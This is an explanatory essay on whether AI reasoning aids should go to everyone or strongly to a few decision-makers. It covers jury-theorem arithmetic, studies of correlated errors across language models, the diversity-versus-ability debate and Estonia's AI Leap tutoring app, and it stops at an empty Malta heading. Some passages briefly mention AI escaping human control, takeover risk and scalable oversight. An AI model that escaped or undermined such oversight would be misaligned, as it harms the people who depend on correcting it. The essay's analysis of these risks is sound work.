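# Using AI to improve human reasoning: help for everyone or strong help for a few

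## The two strategies and the arguments for each

People who want to use AI to improve human reasoning disagree about who should get the help. The broad strategy uses AI to improve the reasoning of a whole population. For example, a voter could ask a chatbot to explain a budget. The concentrated strategy gives strong AI assistance to a small group of researchers or decision-makers, such as ministers, regulators or the heads of AI companies. A minister might ask a forecasting system for the odds that a treaty will hold. Both strategies aim to raise epistemic capacity, which is the ability of a person or group to find out what is true and use it in decisions. Uplift is the gain in that capacity from using an AI tool.

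Suppose a government must decide whether a company may start a risky project in which an AI system would do most of the company's own AI research, too fast for its staff to follow. The company has published safety tests and says they went well. Under the concentrated strategy, the minister, a few advisers and the regulator's engineers would get the best tools available. They would ask a forecasting system how likely the safeguards are to fail within a year, run hundreds of simulated futures with and without a permit, and read a briefing on who stands to gain from each option. Under the broad strategy, voters, journalists and ordinary members of parliament would get the help. A reader who saw the claim "independent tests found the system safe" could click through to the tests, see who paid for them, and look up how often the company had kept its earlier promises.

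The two strategies guard against different failures. Strong help for a few, such as better forecasting tools inside a ministry, can keep a minister from approving a project because of poor information. It does nothing to stop a minister who has excellent forecasts but approves the project anyway because the government gets the gains and everyone else bears the risks. Better-informed voters can punish the government for that at the next election, but they may well miss a technical flaw in the project's tests. Both strategies matter for oversight of advanced AI, meaning the ability of people and institutions to see what AI systems and their developers do, judge it and correct it.

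### Models, trials and two side effects

Most of these tools run on a language model, a program that learns patterns from an enormous amount of text and uses them to write new text in reply to a request. Hantula, Vahti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Epistemic rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, a memorandum for Finland's public innovation fund Sitra, that in practice the text comes from the internet. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not it has been released. Unreleased models matter here because the company that wants the permit may have a stronger one in-house than any the ministry can buy.

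The cleanest way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which chance determines who receives something, so that a difference in results can be traced to it. Researchers might take 1,000 voters, give a randomly chosen 500 a claim-tracing tool, and quiz everyone on the AI project a week later. If the voters had chosen for themselves whether to use the tool, a gap in scores might only mean that curious people are more likely to try new tools. Random assignment removes that explanation. The trial would still be far from showing whether the tool improves the country's decision, because it measures what individuals know, and the country decides only once, which leaves no repeated decisions to compare.

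A quiz taken with the tool at hand would also miss dependence, which means relying on an AI tool so much that one's own skill weakens or fails to develop. Correlated error, in which many people make the same mistake because they share a source such as one AI model, is even harder to detect from individual scores. Ten people who each misremember a fact will often misremember it differently, and arguing about it may correct the mistake. If they had all asked the same model, they would have less to argue about, whether they were cabinet members or voters.

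### Who uses the tool, how strong it is and who controls it

People debating the two strategies tend to treat these three questions as one, as if a tool that everybody uses must also offer only modest help and have no single owner. But a widely used tool can still be narrowly controlled. For example, a government could give every citizen a chatbot and leave a single company to decide how it answers political questions.

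Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might prepare for advanced AI, raises the worry in *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) that if people come to deal with the world mainly through AI systems, whoever can adjust those systems will have a new way to influence what people believe. This is because changing the behaviour of many AI systems at once could be much easier than changing that of many people. A tool can also be under open control but have few users. For example, a public database of checked claims that anyone can inspect may be used regularly by only a few hundred fact-checkers.

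How much AI can help people reason depends partly on money. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers commonly charge by the token. Forethought's *Design Sketches: Collective Epistemics* (2025) roughly estimates that researching and writing a short corrective note for a social media post might take 1,000 tokens, or one to ten cents with a high-quality model. That is almost nothing per reader if thousands of people read the note. By the same estimates, a private assistant that checked every sentence for misleading rhetoric as a person read would use about three million tokens an hour, which at the prices of the time would cost at least a dollar and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. Good help for a whole population is therefore cheap when many people can share one answer and expensive when each person needs their own. Falling prices narrow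 the difference, though the strongest models at any given time will probably remain expensive.

Developers may also deliberately limit a strong model to approved users, a practice called restricted release. This settles all three questions: the users are few, the help is strong, and the developer has control because it chooses the users.

Control over the tools may also become more concentrated. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought expects AI to do more and more of the design and programming of such tools. Computing power would then become the scarce input, and the best tools may come from whoever can pay for it. The article also warns of "trust lock-in": people adopt tools they trust and trust tools that others have adopted, so a mediocre or slanted early tool can become very hard to replace. Forethought would ideally like builders who are both rich and public-spirited, but concedes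 that they may be hard to find. Its fallback is for poorer organisations with better incentives to test other people's tools in public, which costs less than building competing ones.

### Tools for a crowd and tools for a few

Much of the recent discussion starts from Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series that outlines 19 technologies, grouped into five clusters, that people could build with AI. Early versions of some already exist, but the series includes no trials of any of them.

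The collective reasoning cluster covers tools that help people work out what to trust. Provenance tracing, for example, would split a document into single claims, follow each claim's citations back to the original data, and score every link in the chain, checking for sources that only cite each other. Reliability tracking would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into facts, predictions and promises, and count how many proved true or were kept. The strategic awareness cluster includes forecasting on request and automated scenario planning, in which AI systems repeatedly play governments or companies and a "game-master" system decides what happens next. Forethought uses the name "angels-on-the-shoulder" for tools that support one person's decisions, such as briefings, coaching, and warnings before an angry email is sent. The remaining clusters cover negotiation between groups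 and ways to verify agreements without exposing secrets.

Rose Hadshar's *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026) sorts a number of these tools by how many people must adopt them before they do much good. She focuses on tools that would make it harder for a small group to seize power. She describes the piece as a half-hour note that makes only the case in favour, expecting others to make the case against.

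| Tool | What it would do | Who has to adopt it, according to Hadshar |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance tracing, reliability tracking, rhetoric highlighting | Show where claims come from, who has been right before, and which sentences mislead | Much of the social benefit needs wide use and wide trust; academics, lawyers and economists could still do a good deal with them alone |
| Coordination tools | Help groups find common ground and act together | For some of the benefits, most of civil society |
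| Automated open-source intelligence | Piece together what powerful actors are doing from public information | Journalists could be enough |
| Forecasting and scenario planning | Estimate what is likely and explore what might follow from a choice | Influential elites could be enough, with some danger of misuse |
| Reflection aids and "guardian angels" | Question a person's reasoning and flag decisions they may regret | A handful of key decision-makers could be enough |

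The top row fits both strategies, as reliability tracking shows. Ten economists who look up a politician's record will give better advice, but the politician has little reason to make more careful promises until enough voters look at the record too. Forethought hopes the tool will help mostly by changing that incentive, since pundits and politicians now face so few consequences for being wrong.

Hadshar's sorting also concerns what could work, not what is likely to happen or to turn out well. Hadshar places forecasting among the tools that a few elites could use to good effect. Forethought's *Design sketches: tools for strategic awareness* (2026), by contrast, argues that such tools are most likely to be beneficial if they spread widely, because a public with access to similar analyses is harder to manipulate. It predicts, however, that the main users will be governments, companies and other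 organisations, at least until the tools become both good and cheap.

### Raising the floor or the ceiling

The floor is the minimum level at which everyone reasons, and the ceiling is the level the clearest thinkers reach. Forethought leaves open which matters more and calls for further work on which situations need a higher floor for good outcomes and which need a higher ceiling. The permit decision could need either. If the danger lies in a subtle fault in the safety tests that only a dozen specialists could find, a higher ceiling would help more, because better-informed voters will not find the fault. But if parliament has the final vote and a lobbying campaign has misled half its members, the floor matters more, since one brilliant analyst at the ministry will not change the result of the vote.

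Elites may not be able to keep making good decisions if the public's reasoning gets worse. In Forethought's sketch of a bad future, companies and states with plenty of computing power easily distract the public and outmanoeuvre their critics, but their own judgement also gets worse because their AI systems learn from the same polluted public information. In a footnote, Forethought allows that elites might instead keep excellent information for themselves and choose to leave everyone else confused indefinitely. It does not know which is more likely. If bad public information also harms elites' judgement, even people who care only about the quality of top-level decisions have a reason to help the public reason well. If it doesn't, the people best placed to improve public reasoning may prefer that it stay poor.

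Lukas Finnveden (2024), in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, wants frontier AI companies and governments to see early what AI advice can do, because they will have the best access to the newest models and their decisions most need to be well informed. Finnveden argues that the vast majority of powerful people do not want AI to escape human control, so if it does, the most likely cause is an "unforced error" by people who underestimated the risk. Finnveden estimates that the chance of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if everyone had well-calibrated beliefs. That estimate is a personal judgement, and it assumes that the people in charge would act on what they learned.

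Finnveden wants access to the tools to spread quickly rather than stay with those at the top. If the tools become powerful enough, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that each can check what the others do with them. The early demonstrations are also meant to help with this. Once outsiders see how well an AI system can forecast, they may worry about how far ahead the AI companies will soon be, and press for transparency and ways to check the companies' methods. People will also more readily agree to rely on a method before they know whether it will contradict them.

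Finnveden is less sure that demonstrations change minds, and suspects that early work with governments would meet so much friction that it would be better to improve the tools elsewhere first. One project on Finnveden's list serves either strategy. It consists of experiments on which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth when answers are hard to verify. This is close to scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people judge AI work they could not check unaided.

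### Bringing useful tools forward

Planning for this may be worthwhile even though companies will presumably build whatever sells, because some tools could arrive much sooner with outside effort. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, accept that the market will get to most valuable applications before long, and that outside effort might speed up the obviously profitable ones by only weeks or a few months. But tools that are less commercially appealing or harder to imagine could arrive many months or even years sooner.

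AI advances so quickly that getting a useful tool even a few months earlier could matter. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt care about the order in which capabilities arrive. Governments can sign a safety agreement in time if a tool to verify it exists before the dangerous system it covers, but a tool that arrives half a year later may be too late. A group that wants such a tool sooner can collect the data it needs, such as records of how past decisions went wrong, write tests for developers to aim at, or build software around existing models to make them better at one task. It can also persuade those who control large amounts of computing power to devote some to the tool, or work on obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as an awkward interface or an untrusted brand. A small team can begin much of this work without anyone's permission, whereas slowing down a dangerous technology usually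 takes agreement among many parties.

The argument is plausible, but its numbers are guesses. Zershaaneh Qureshi (2025), in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, offers a historical parallel. The mRNA technology behind some Covid-19 vaccines had been shown to work by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived in late 2020. This shows that a product can arrive long after it becomes possible, but not how much of that delay a determined group could remove for a forecasting tool. Qureshi is more cautious about the scale of the effort and wants a few hundred people in the field, while Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want perhaps 30% of everyone working on existential risk to focus on it. One objection Qureshi takes seriously is that better forecasting could make AI systems better at planning, which is itself a dangerous ability.

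Some methods of speeding up this work favour the few and others favour the many, though the case for speed itself favours neither. Winning over the people who allocate computing power means persuading a small number of executives and officials, who will probably want tools for their own problems. Work on interfaces and trusted brands is most useful when there are millions of users. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt themselves warn that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain power and hold it at everyone else's expense. A hurried programme could accidentally help them do so if they were the easiest customers to reach.

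### The case for each, and for doing both

The main advantage of the concentrated strategy is that it can be adopted quickly. If the most important decisions come within a few years, a small number of people will make them, and equipping a few hundred people is far easier than equipping a few hundred million. These few can use expensive models, get training, and have staff check the output. If disasters come mostly from error, as Finnveden believes, a given amount of help prevents the most harm when it goes to these decision-makers.

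There are two objections to giving strong help to a few people. First, they may not want it. Forethought's *Design Sketches: Angels-on-the-Shoulder* (2026) points out that those who would gain most from a tool that questions their reasoning may be among the least likely to adopt it, a concern it raises particularly about decision-makers in governments and AI companies. Second, they may want it for the wrong purposes. Forethought fears that foresight tools could make it easier to scheme at others' expense, and that if the tools keep improving as users spend more on computing, the richest actors will use them to increase their advantage.

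Hantula and colleagues make the democratic argument for the broad strategy. Knowledge about complex issues tends to be concentrated in what they call an epistemic elite, and over time the gap between this group and most citizens can erode the legitimacy of decisions and trust in them. They want everyone to have equal access to truthful information about AI, equal chances to understand it and take part in decisions about it, and freedom from manipulation while forming a view. However, their argument concerns public influence over AI development and only indirectly the use of AI to improve people's reasoning, since a citizen could have all of these rights without using a reasoning tool such as a provenance tracer.

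A more ambitious version comes from Raymond Douglas (2025), in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*. Douglas reasons that hardly anyone wants the world to end, so if people cause it to end, they will have failed somewhere at understanding, cooperating or steering their institutions. A society that passed some threshold of competence in those things could largely remove the danger, and AI might help it get there. One reader of the essay objected that in 1980 the internet would have sounded like an even greater force for coordination and good sense than language models do now, yet it made matters both better and worse. Another asked why the result would not be a few factions that are each peaceful and well informed internally, but wrong about something crucial and in conflict with one another. The internet comparison is harder to dismiss, because it concerns something that has already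 happened with a technology of almost universal reach.

The discussion under Douglas's essay also contains a good argument for combining the two strategies. A participant who defended the approach suspected that uses requiring everyone to have their own model could run on Claude 4, then a new model family from the AI company Anthropic. Tasks that may need much stronger systems, such as international coordination and overseeing AI labs, require comparatively few users. If that is right, the two strategies hardly compete for the same resource. Far more capable models have come out since, which makes the claim about ordinary users easier to believe but doesn't show whether they will adopt the tools.

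Qureshi argues for a similar mix because the most powerful actors will have better technology by default. Qureshi proposes making decision-making tools widely accessible and also equipping key institutions to use them. Institutions can also pass on the benefits of strong tools to people who never use them. For example, Forethought imagines newspaper articles that draw on automated analysis of public records, and ordinary search results that include forecasts.

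For the AI project, a mixture would mean strong forecasting for the regulator, cheap claim-tracing for the public, and access to the regulator's tools for the opposition. The last part is the hardest, because a party can have the same software as the government and still have no way of knowing whether to believe its advice, which is hard to check. According to Finnveden's *Project ideas: Epistemics* (2024), a body with its own AI engineers could test a developer's claims by repeating key experiments or even a whole training run, while a body without them has to rely on track records and the word of people it trusts. Finnveden proposes working out exactly which skills government auditors, opposition parties and foreign allies would need for such checks, and urging them to start acquiring those skills.

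## When many slightly better judges beat a few excellent ones

The oldest mathematical argument for letting many people decide is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. It concerns a group that votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most of them land the right way.

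For an odd number of voters *n*, each with a chance *p* of being right, the chance that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k}\,(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum runs from a bare majority to all voters. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, there is a 43.2% chance that exactly two are right and a 21.6% chance that all three are, so the majority is right about 65% of the time.

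### 101 voters and one AI

With 101 voters, small differences in individual accuracy have large effects.

| Who decides | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| 101 independent voters, each right 45% of the time | about 16% |
| 101 independent voters, each right 55% of the time | about 84% |
| 101 independent voters, each right 60% of the time | about 98% |
| One expert who is right 90% of the time | 90% |
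| 41 voters who copy an AI that is right 90% of the time, and 60 independent voters at 55% | about 90% |
| 11 voters who copy the same AI, and 90 independent voters at 55% | about 93% |

When each voter is right 55% of the time, the expert beats the crowd, and it would take about 160 voters to match the expert. But if each of the 101 voters improves from 55% to 60%, the crowd comfortably beats the expert. It also beats the majority vote of three independent experts, which would be right about 97% of the time, but not that of five, which would be right 99% of the time. The theorem reverses when voters are right less than half the time, so adding voters makes the result worse. A tool that moved misinformed voters from 45% to 55% would therefore raise the group's chance of being right from 16% to 84%, while the same ten-point improvement in voters already at 60% could raise their group's chance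 by at most two points.

Now suppose that 41 of the voters at 55% start repeating the answer of one AI that is right 90% of the time. If the AI is right, the correct side needs only 10 more votes from the other 60 people, who will supply about 33. If the AI is wrong, 51 of those 60 would have to be right, which has less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The AI's answer therefore nearly always decides the vote, and the majority is right about 90% of the time. That is better than the 84% without the AI, but worse than the 98% the group would reach if every voter improved by five points and still judged independently. Yet the average voter is right 69% of the time in the group with the AI, and only 60% of the time in the group with the independent gain. Testing people one at a time would therefore favor the AI, even though the independent gain leads to better group decisions.

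The problem is that too many people copy the AI. With 11 followers instead of 41, the majority is right about 93% of the time, because the other 90 voters can still outvote the followers on some of the occasions when the AI is wrong. A standard rule for combining independent judgements weights each by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which gives an adviser who is right 90% of the time about as much weight as 11 voters who are each right 55% of the time.

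In a large electorate, a small share of followers is enough to make the majority wrong. If 10% of a million voters copy a leader who is wrong and the rest are right 55% of the time, only about 495,000 people vote correctly and the wrong side wins. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) studies this kind of "opinion leader" model, in which each voter copies a leader with some fixed probability. For voters who are right 55% of the time on their own, its formula puts the limit on copying at about 9%. Below that limit, a big enough electorate will almost certainly be right even when the leader is wrong. The paper also converts copying into correlation, which runs from 0 for unrelated votes to 1 for votes that always match. When the leader is no more accurate than the voters, the 9% limit corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.01 between any two votes, which would be very hard to notice.

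Votes can be correlated even when nobody copies anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another as they vote, but they may still have read the same misleading report. In a more realistic version of the theorem, larger groups still do better, but their reliability levels off at roughly the chance that the shared evidence points to the right answer. An AI that millions of people consult would be part of that shared evidence.

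### How often AI models make the same mistake

One remedy might be for people to use different AI models. If the 41 followers split almost equally among three models that were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. The benefit therefore depends largely on whether models from different companies fail on different questions.

Language models often get the same questions wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built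 them. If that pattern continues, better models will be less useful for catching each other's mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models contains. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r*, the estimate is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality should have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

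Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a different task with fixed answers. Assuming human annotators are interchangeable, Kohli estimates that ten of them are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, so people also make correlated errors, though apparently fewer than the panel.

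*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question about Colombian law wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting doesn't identify which one.

Voting or choosing among models' answers cannot solve a problem that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only 2.3%, so comparing models two at a time would have understated the risk. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to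 8%.

Mixing models from different developers may help less than it seems. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. That rate is the product of their separate error rates plus an amount that depends on the correlation between their errors. Among 15 models with openly available weights, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under a different method of reading the models' internal states. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, so a more accurate second model may be a better check than one from a different developer.

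A person who consults several AI models cannot tell any of this from the models' answers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, split with at least two on each side in 61% of cases, although their majority is almost always right. In their simulations, advisers with correlated errors split less often and were unanimously wrong more often. People who take agreement as a sign of accuracy might therefore trust a bad panel more than a good one.

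It is less clear whether models' shared errors have already spread to people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. It also compared crowd forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, before and after the release of ChatGPT, and found no clear sign that they had moved towards the models' errors. However, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled forecasters, so ordinary AI users could be more susceptible.

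More agreement is also not always a bad sign. In an experiment described in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), AI advice made people's choices more alike, partly because it gave them useful information. Each of the 41 voters has a good reason to copy an AI that is right more often than they are, but if they all copy it, the group loses 41 separate opinions.

### Diverse groups and groups of the best

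The jury theorem treats voters as interchangeable. In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page made the bolder claim that "diversity trumps ability", meaning that a group of varied problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals.

Hong and Page's evidence came partly from a computer simulation in which simple search programs looked for the highest value among 2,000 points arranged in a circle. Each program had three different step lengths between 1 and 20, such as 4, 12 and 13. It moved ahead by one of those steps whenever that led to a higher value, and stopped when none of them did. When one program in a group got stuck, another continued from the same point. There were 6,840 possible programs, and ten chosen at random did better together than the ten that scored highest alone. Hong and Page thought the top ten did worse as a group because they resembled one another and so got stuck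 in the same places.

They also offered a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), called trivial once its errors were corrected. It assumes that no program always finds the answer alone, that all of them together always do, and that extra copies of a program add nothing. Thompson gives an example with six programs. A group of 50 picked at random, with repeats allowed, will almost certainly include all six. The best 50 out of 10,000 picked the same way will almost certainly all be copies of the single best program. The first group does better because the second contains only one program, a situation that cannot arise when an employer chooses among job applicants.

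Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed the explanation. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing two programs' step lengths position by position. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity on that measure, they did worse than a typical random group, so she attributed the result to randomness rather than diversity.

The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in 2019, arguing that the result depends on how one measures diversity. This matters because the measure, as Thompson describes it, rates the programs 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they use the same three steps. Page also replied to Thompson, and *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) supports Thompson against that reply. It also adds a theorem in which ability trumps diversity.

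Thompson's criticism of the theorem is convincing, but the simulation still supports a narrower claim. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts when a problem has many tempting but inferior solutions and many possible ways to search. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports earlier findings that diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity, while ability matters more when they solve hard technical problems. A shared AI could weaken a varied group even where variety helps. If ten people with different backgrounds all start from the same AI-written draft, they may settle on the same inferior solution.

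### Landemore for the many, Brennan for the knowledgeable

The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses both results to defend democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that because nobody knows in advance which viewpoint a political problem will require, including more people is the most dependable way to get enough variety. In her account, discussion then combines their different ideas, and majority voting cancels out many of their separate mistakes. *Fatal errors* disputes both the claim that including more people provides the needed variety and the theorem behind it.

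In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that voters' mistakes do not cancel out, because many voters are wrong in the same direction. Voters also have little reason to learn more, since a single vote almost never changes an election. Brennan thinks citizens have a right to competent government, and he takes seriously giving more political power to people who know more, for example through extra votes for those who pass a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Estlund's objection that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who the more competent people are, so those left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest.

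In terms of the jury theorem, Landemore and Brennan disagree about whether voters are usually more likely to be right than wrong, and about how often they make the same mistakes. An AI tool that made voters better informed would strengthen Landemore's case, but if nearly everyone used the same one, it would also produce the shared mistakes that worry Brennan.

### Which decisions need a higher floor and which a higher ceiling

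The better strategy may depend on how individual contributions combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished three kinds of public good (a benefit that everyone shares), in which the amount available depends on the total contributed, the smallest contribution or the largest. Hirshleifer was not writing about reasoning or AI, but the distinction helps to illustrate when a decision would benefit more from improving the weakest reasoning and when it would benefit more from improving the best.

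Keeping a secret is a weakest-link task. If any of 500 officials can let an attacker in by believing a fake email, giving the ten cleverest an excellent AI assistant barely helps. All 500 need to be able to recognise the fake, so the judgement of the least skilled official matters most. The same holds for a treaty that any one of 20 governments can block because its advisers have misread it.

A referendum is closer to the case in which the total counts. Small gains across the electorate can change the result even if no single voter is excellent, provided voters do not all pick up the same error. Helping everyone has its clearest advantage here, and the voters' independence matters as much as the strength of the tool.

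Finding a hidden fault in an AI company's safety tests is a best-shot task, because only one person has to find it. This favours the concentrated strategy, as long as others can recognise the discovery. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models almost always had the right answer, but their vote often failed to select it. If one engineer has found a real fault and nine say there is none, a minister deciding whom to believe needs enough understanding to follow the argument, or a way to test it.

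People also have different reasons to make an effort in each case. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, participants left the work to others least when the smallest contribution counted and most when the largest did. Similarly, everyone may assume that somebody more capable is already checking the safety tests. A government that relies on a few excellent checkers would therefore have to appoint and pay them, because strong tools alone would not ensure that anyone did the work.

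## National programmes that give people AI: Estonia and Malta

Estonia and Malta have each adopted the broad strategy nationally. Estonia gives upper secondary students a version of ChatGPT that guides them towards an answer instead of supplying it. Malta gives a free year of a commercial AI product to residents aged 14 and over who finish three short courses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a partner in both programmes. They have reached tens of thousands of people, but nobody yet knows whether those people reason better as a result. Trials in other countries suggest that the effect depends heavily on how the tool behaves and who uses it.

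### Estonia's app that holds back the answer

Estonian students took up AI well before their teachers did. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, cites research in which 90% of upper secondary students had used AI for learning by early 2024. Ten months later, 47% of teachers had still never used it in their work. Apolitical, an online network for public servants, describes later worries that students were collecting finished answers without learning to work them out, and that strong students might use AI to get further ahead while weaker ones relied on it and fell behind.

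The national response was AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), which began in 2025 and is named after Tiger Leap, the 1990s programme that put computers into every Estonian school. AI Leap developed its central app, which runs on ChatGPT, with OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu. When a student requests an essay on the Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, whereas ordinary ChatGPT simply writes the essay. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for what a good tutor does, such as helping students plan, asking them to explain their reasoning and prompting them to catch their own mistakes. The programme continuously tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it where it falls short. The app keeps its answers short and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

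From August 2025, teachers had free premium accounts for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, along with training and groups in which colleagues compared what worked in their classrooms. Students had to wait until late January 2026, partly because Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI apps in lessons until parliament changed the law in December. The pilot year covered about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 4,900 teachers, at 154 of the country's 156 upper secondary schools. Its budget was €4 million, or about €160 per person, with half from the education ministry and half from private partners.

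By March 2026, 7,700 of some 20,000 students had opened accounts, and just under half of those, fewer than 4,000, used the app each week. A presentation by the programme's head, Ivo Visak (TI-Hüpe, 2026), gives figures for May, when 12,417 students had accounts, about 63% of those invited, and 5,705 used the app that month, or 29% of those invited. AI Leap had aimed for 80% of students to open an account and for 60% of account holders to be active each month, but only 46% were. Since a similar share had used the app each week in March, account holders seem to have been using it less in May. OpenAI has written that its education version of ChatGPT "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia, but that is close to the number of students who were offered it, and far fewer use it. According to Apolitical, AI Leap isn't trying to increase use for its own sake, but the app cannot do much to raise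 the minimum level of reasoning if most students don't use it.

About 900 students tried the app in autumn 2025 and liked getting questions instead of answers. A survey in spring 2026 was much less favourable. Students rated their overall satisfaction at 3.07 on average, against a target of 4.2, and far more would have advised a friend against the app than for it. Some praised it for behaving like an assistant teacher, but common complaints were that it asked too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT was better. Only 182 students answered, so the scores are a rough guide. The complaint about ChatGPT still points to a weakness in the design, because the students who most want a quick answer can get one free from the commercial version.

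Schools also differ in how well they can use what they are given. Helis Luks, a student who worked as an intern for AI Leap, interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools. In Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), Luks reports that people at some schools did not know how to create an account or change a password. The students Luks considered most at risk used AI superficially, cared mainly about the result, and could not recognise false information. They might never develop good study skills. The most common type of student also cared mainly about results and trusted the AI's answers, but checked them. Jaana Kivi, who interviewed seven mathematics teachers for a 2026 master's thesis, heard that students often used AI just to get the solution fast.

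The programme may have changed teachers' habits more than students'. By spring 2026 more than 90% of surveyed teachers had used AI at work, and they estimated that it saved them 1.8 hours a week. Over the school year, the share who had changed the homework they set because of AI rose from 66% to 71%, while the share who had changed how they assess students barely rose, from 29% to 31%.

### What the Estonian trial can show

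The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial of the app with Stanford University and OpenAI. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a study of nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months, while AI Leap gives a figure of more than 9,000. The researchers combine chat logs with standardised tests and track motivation, persistence and how well students plan and monitor their own work. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Estonia Is Fighting Brain Rot*, they measured students' cognitive skills and attitudes to learning before and after the rollout, and hoped to announce early results in 2026. They had published none by early December. AI Leap now plans to release interim results during the 2026/27 school year and the full findings a year later.

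Meanwhile, Estonia is adding vocational schools and the new tenth grade to the programme this school year. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's education information network, put this expansion at a further 38,000 students.

Covering the whole country at once was fair to students, but it makes the app's effect harder to isolate, because almost every upper secondary school in Estonia has the app and any student can open ordinary ChatGPT. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes a simpler trial, with 1,763 students at 12 schools. Some of their 48 mathematics classes were randomly assigned to use Gemini's tutoring mode in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, while the others carried on as usual.

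Researchers can also vary how a tool works. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students from ten Taipei high schools took a Python programming course, and some were randomly assigned to receive practice problems chosen for them by an algorithm. This kind of trial can show which of two designs works better, but not whether students would have learned more with no AI at all. Neither OpenAI nor Apolitical specifies which groups the Estonian trial compares, so it is unclear which of these questions it will answer.

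OpenAI's system includes automatic graders that score a conversation on whether the student reached their goal and whether the exchange followed good teaching principles. High scores could mean only that the app behaved as its designers intended. The system also includes standardised tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory, which would be better evidence. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, so it helps that outside specialists developed those tests and that two universities share the work, although students take the tests through ChatGPT.

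### Malta's course and its unpublished contract

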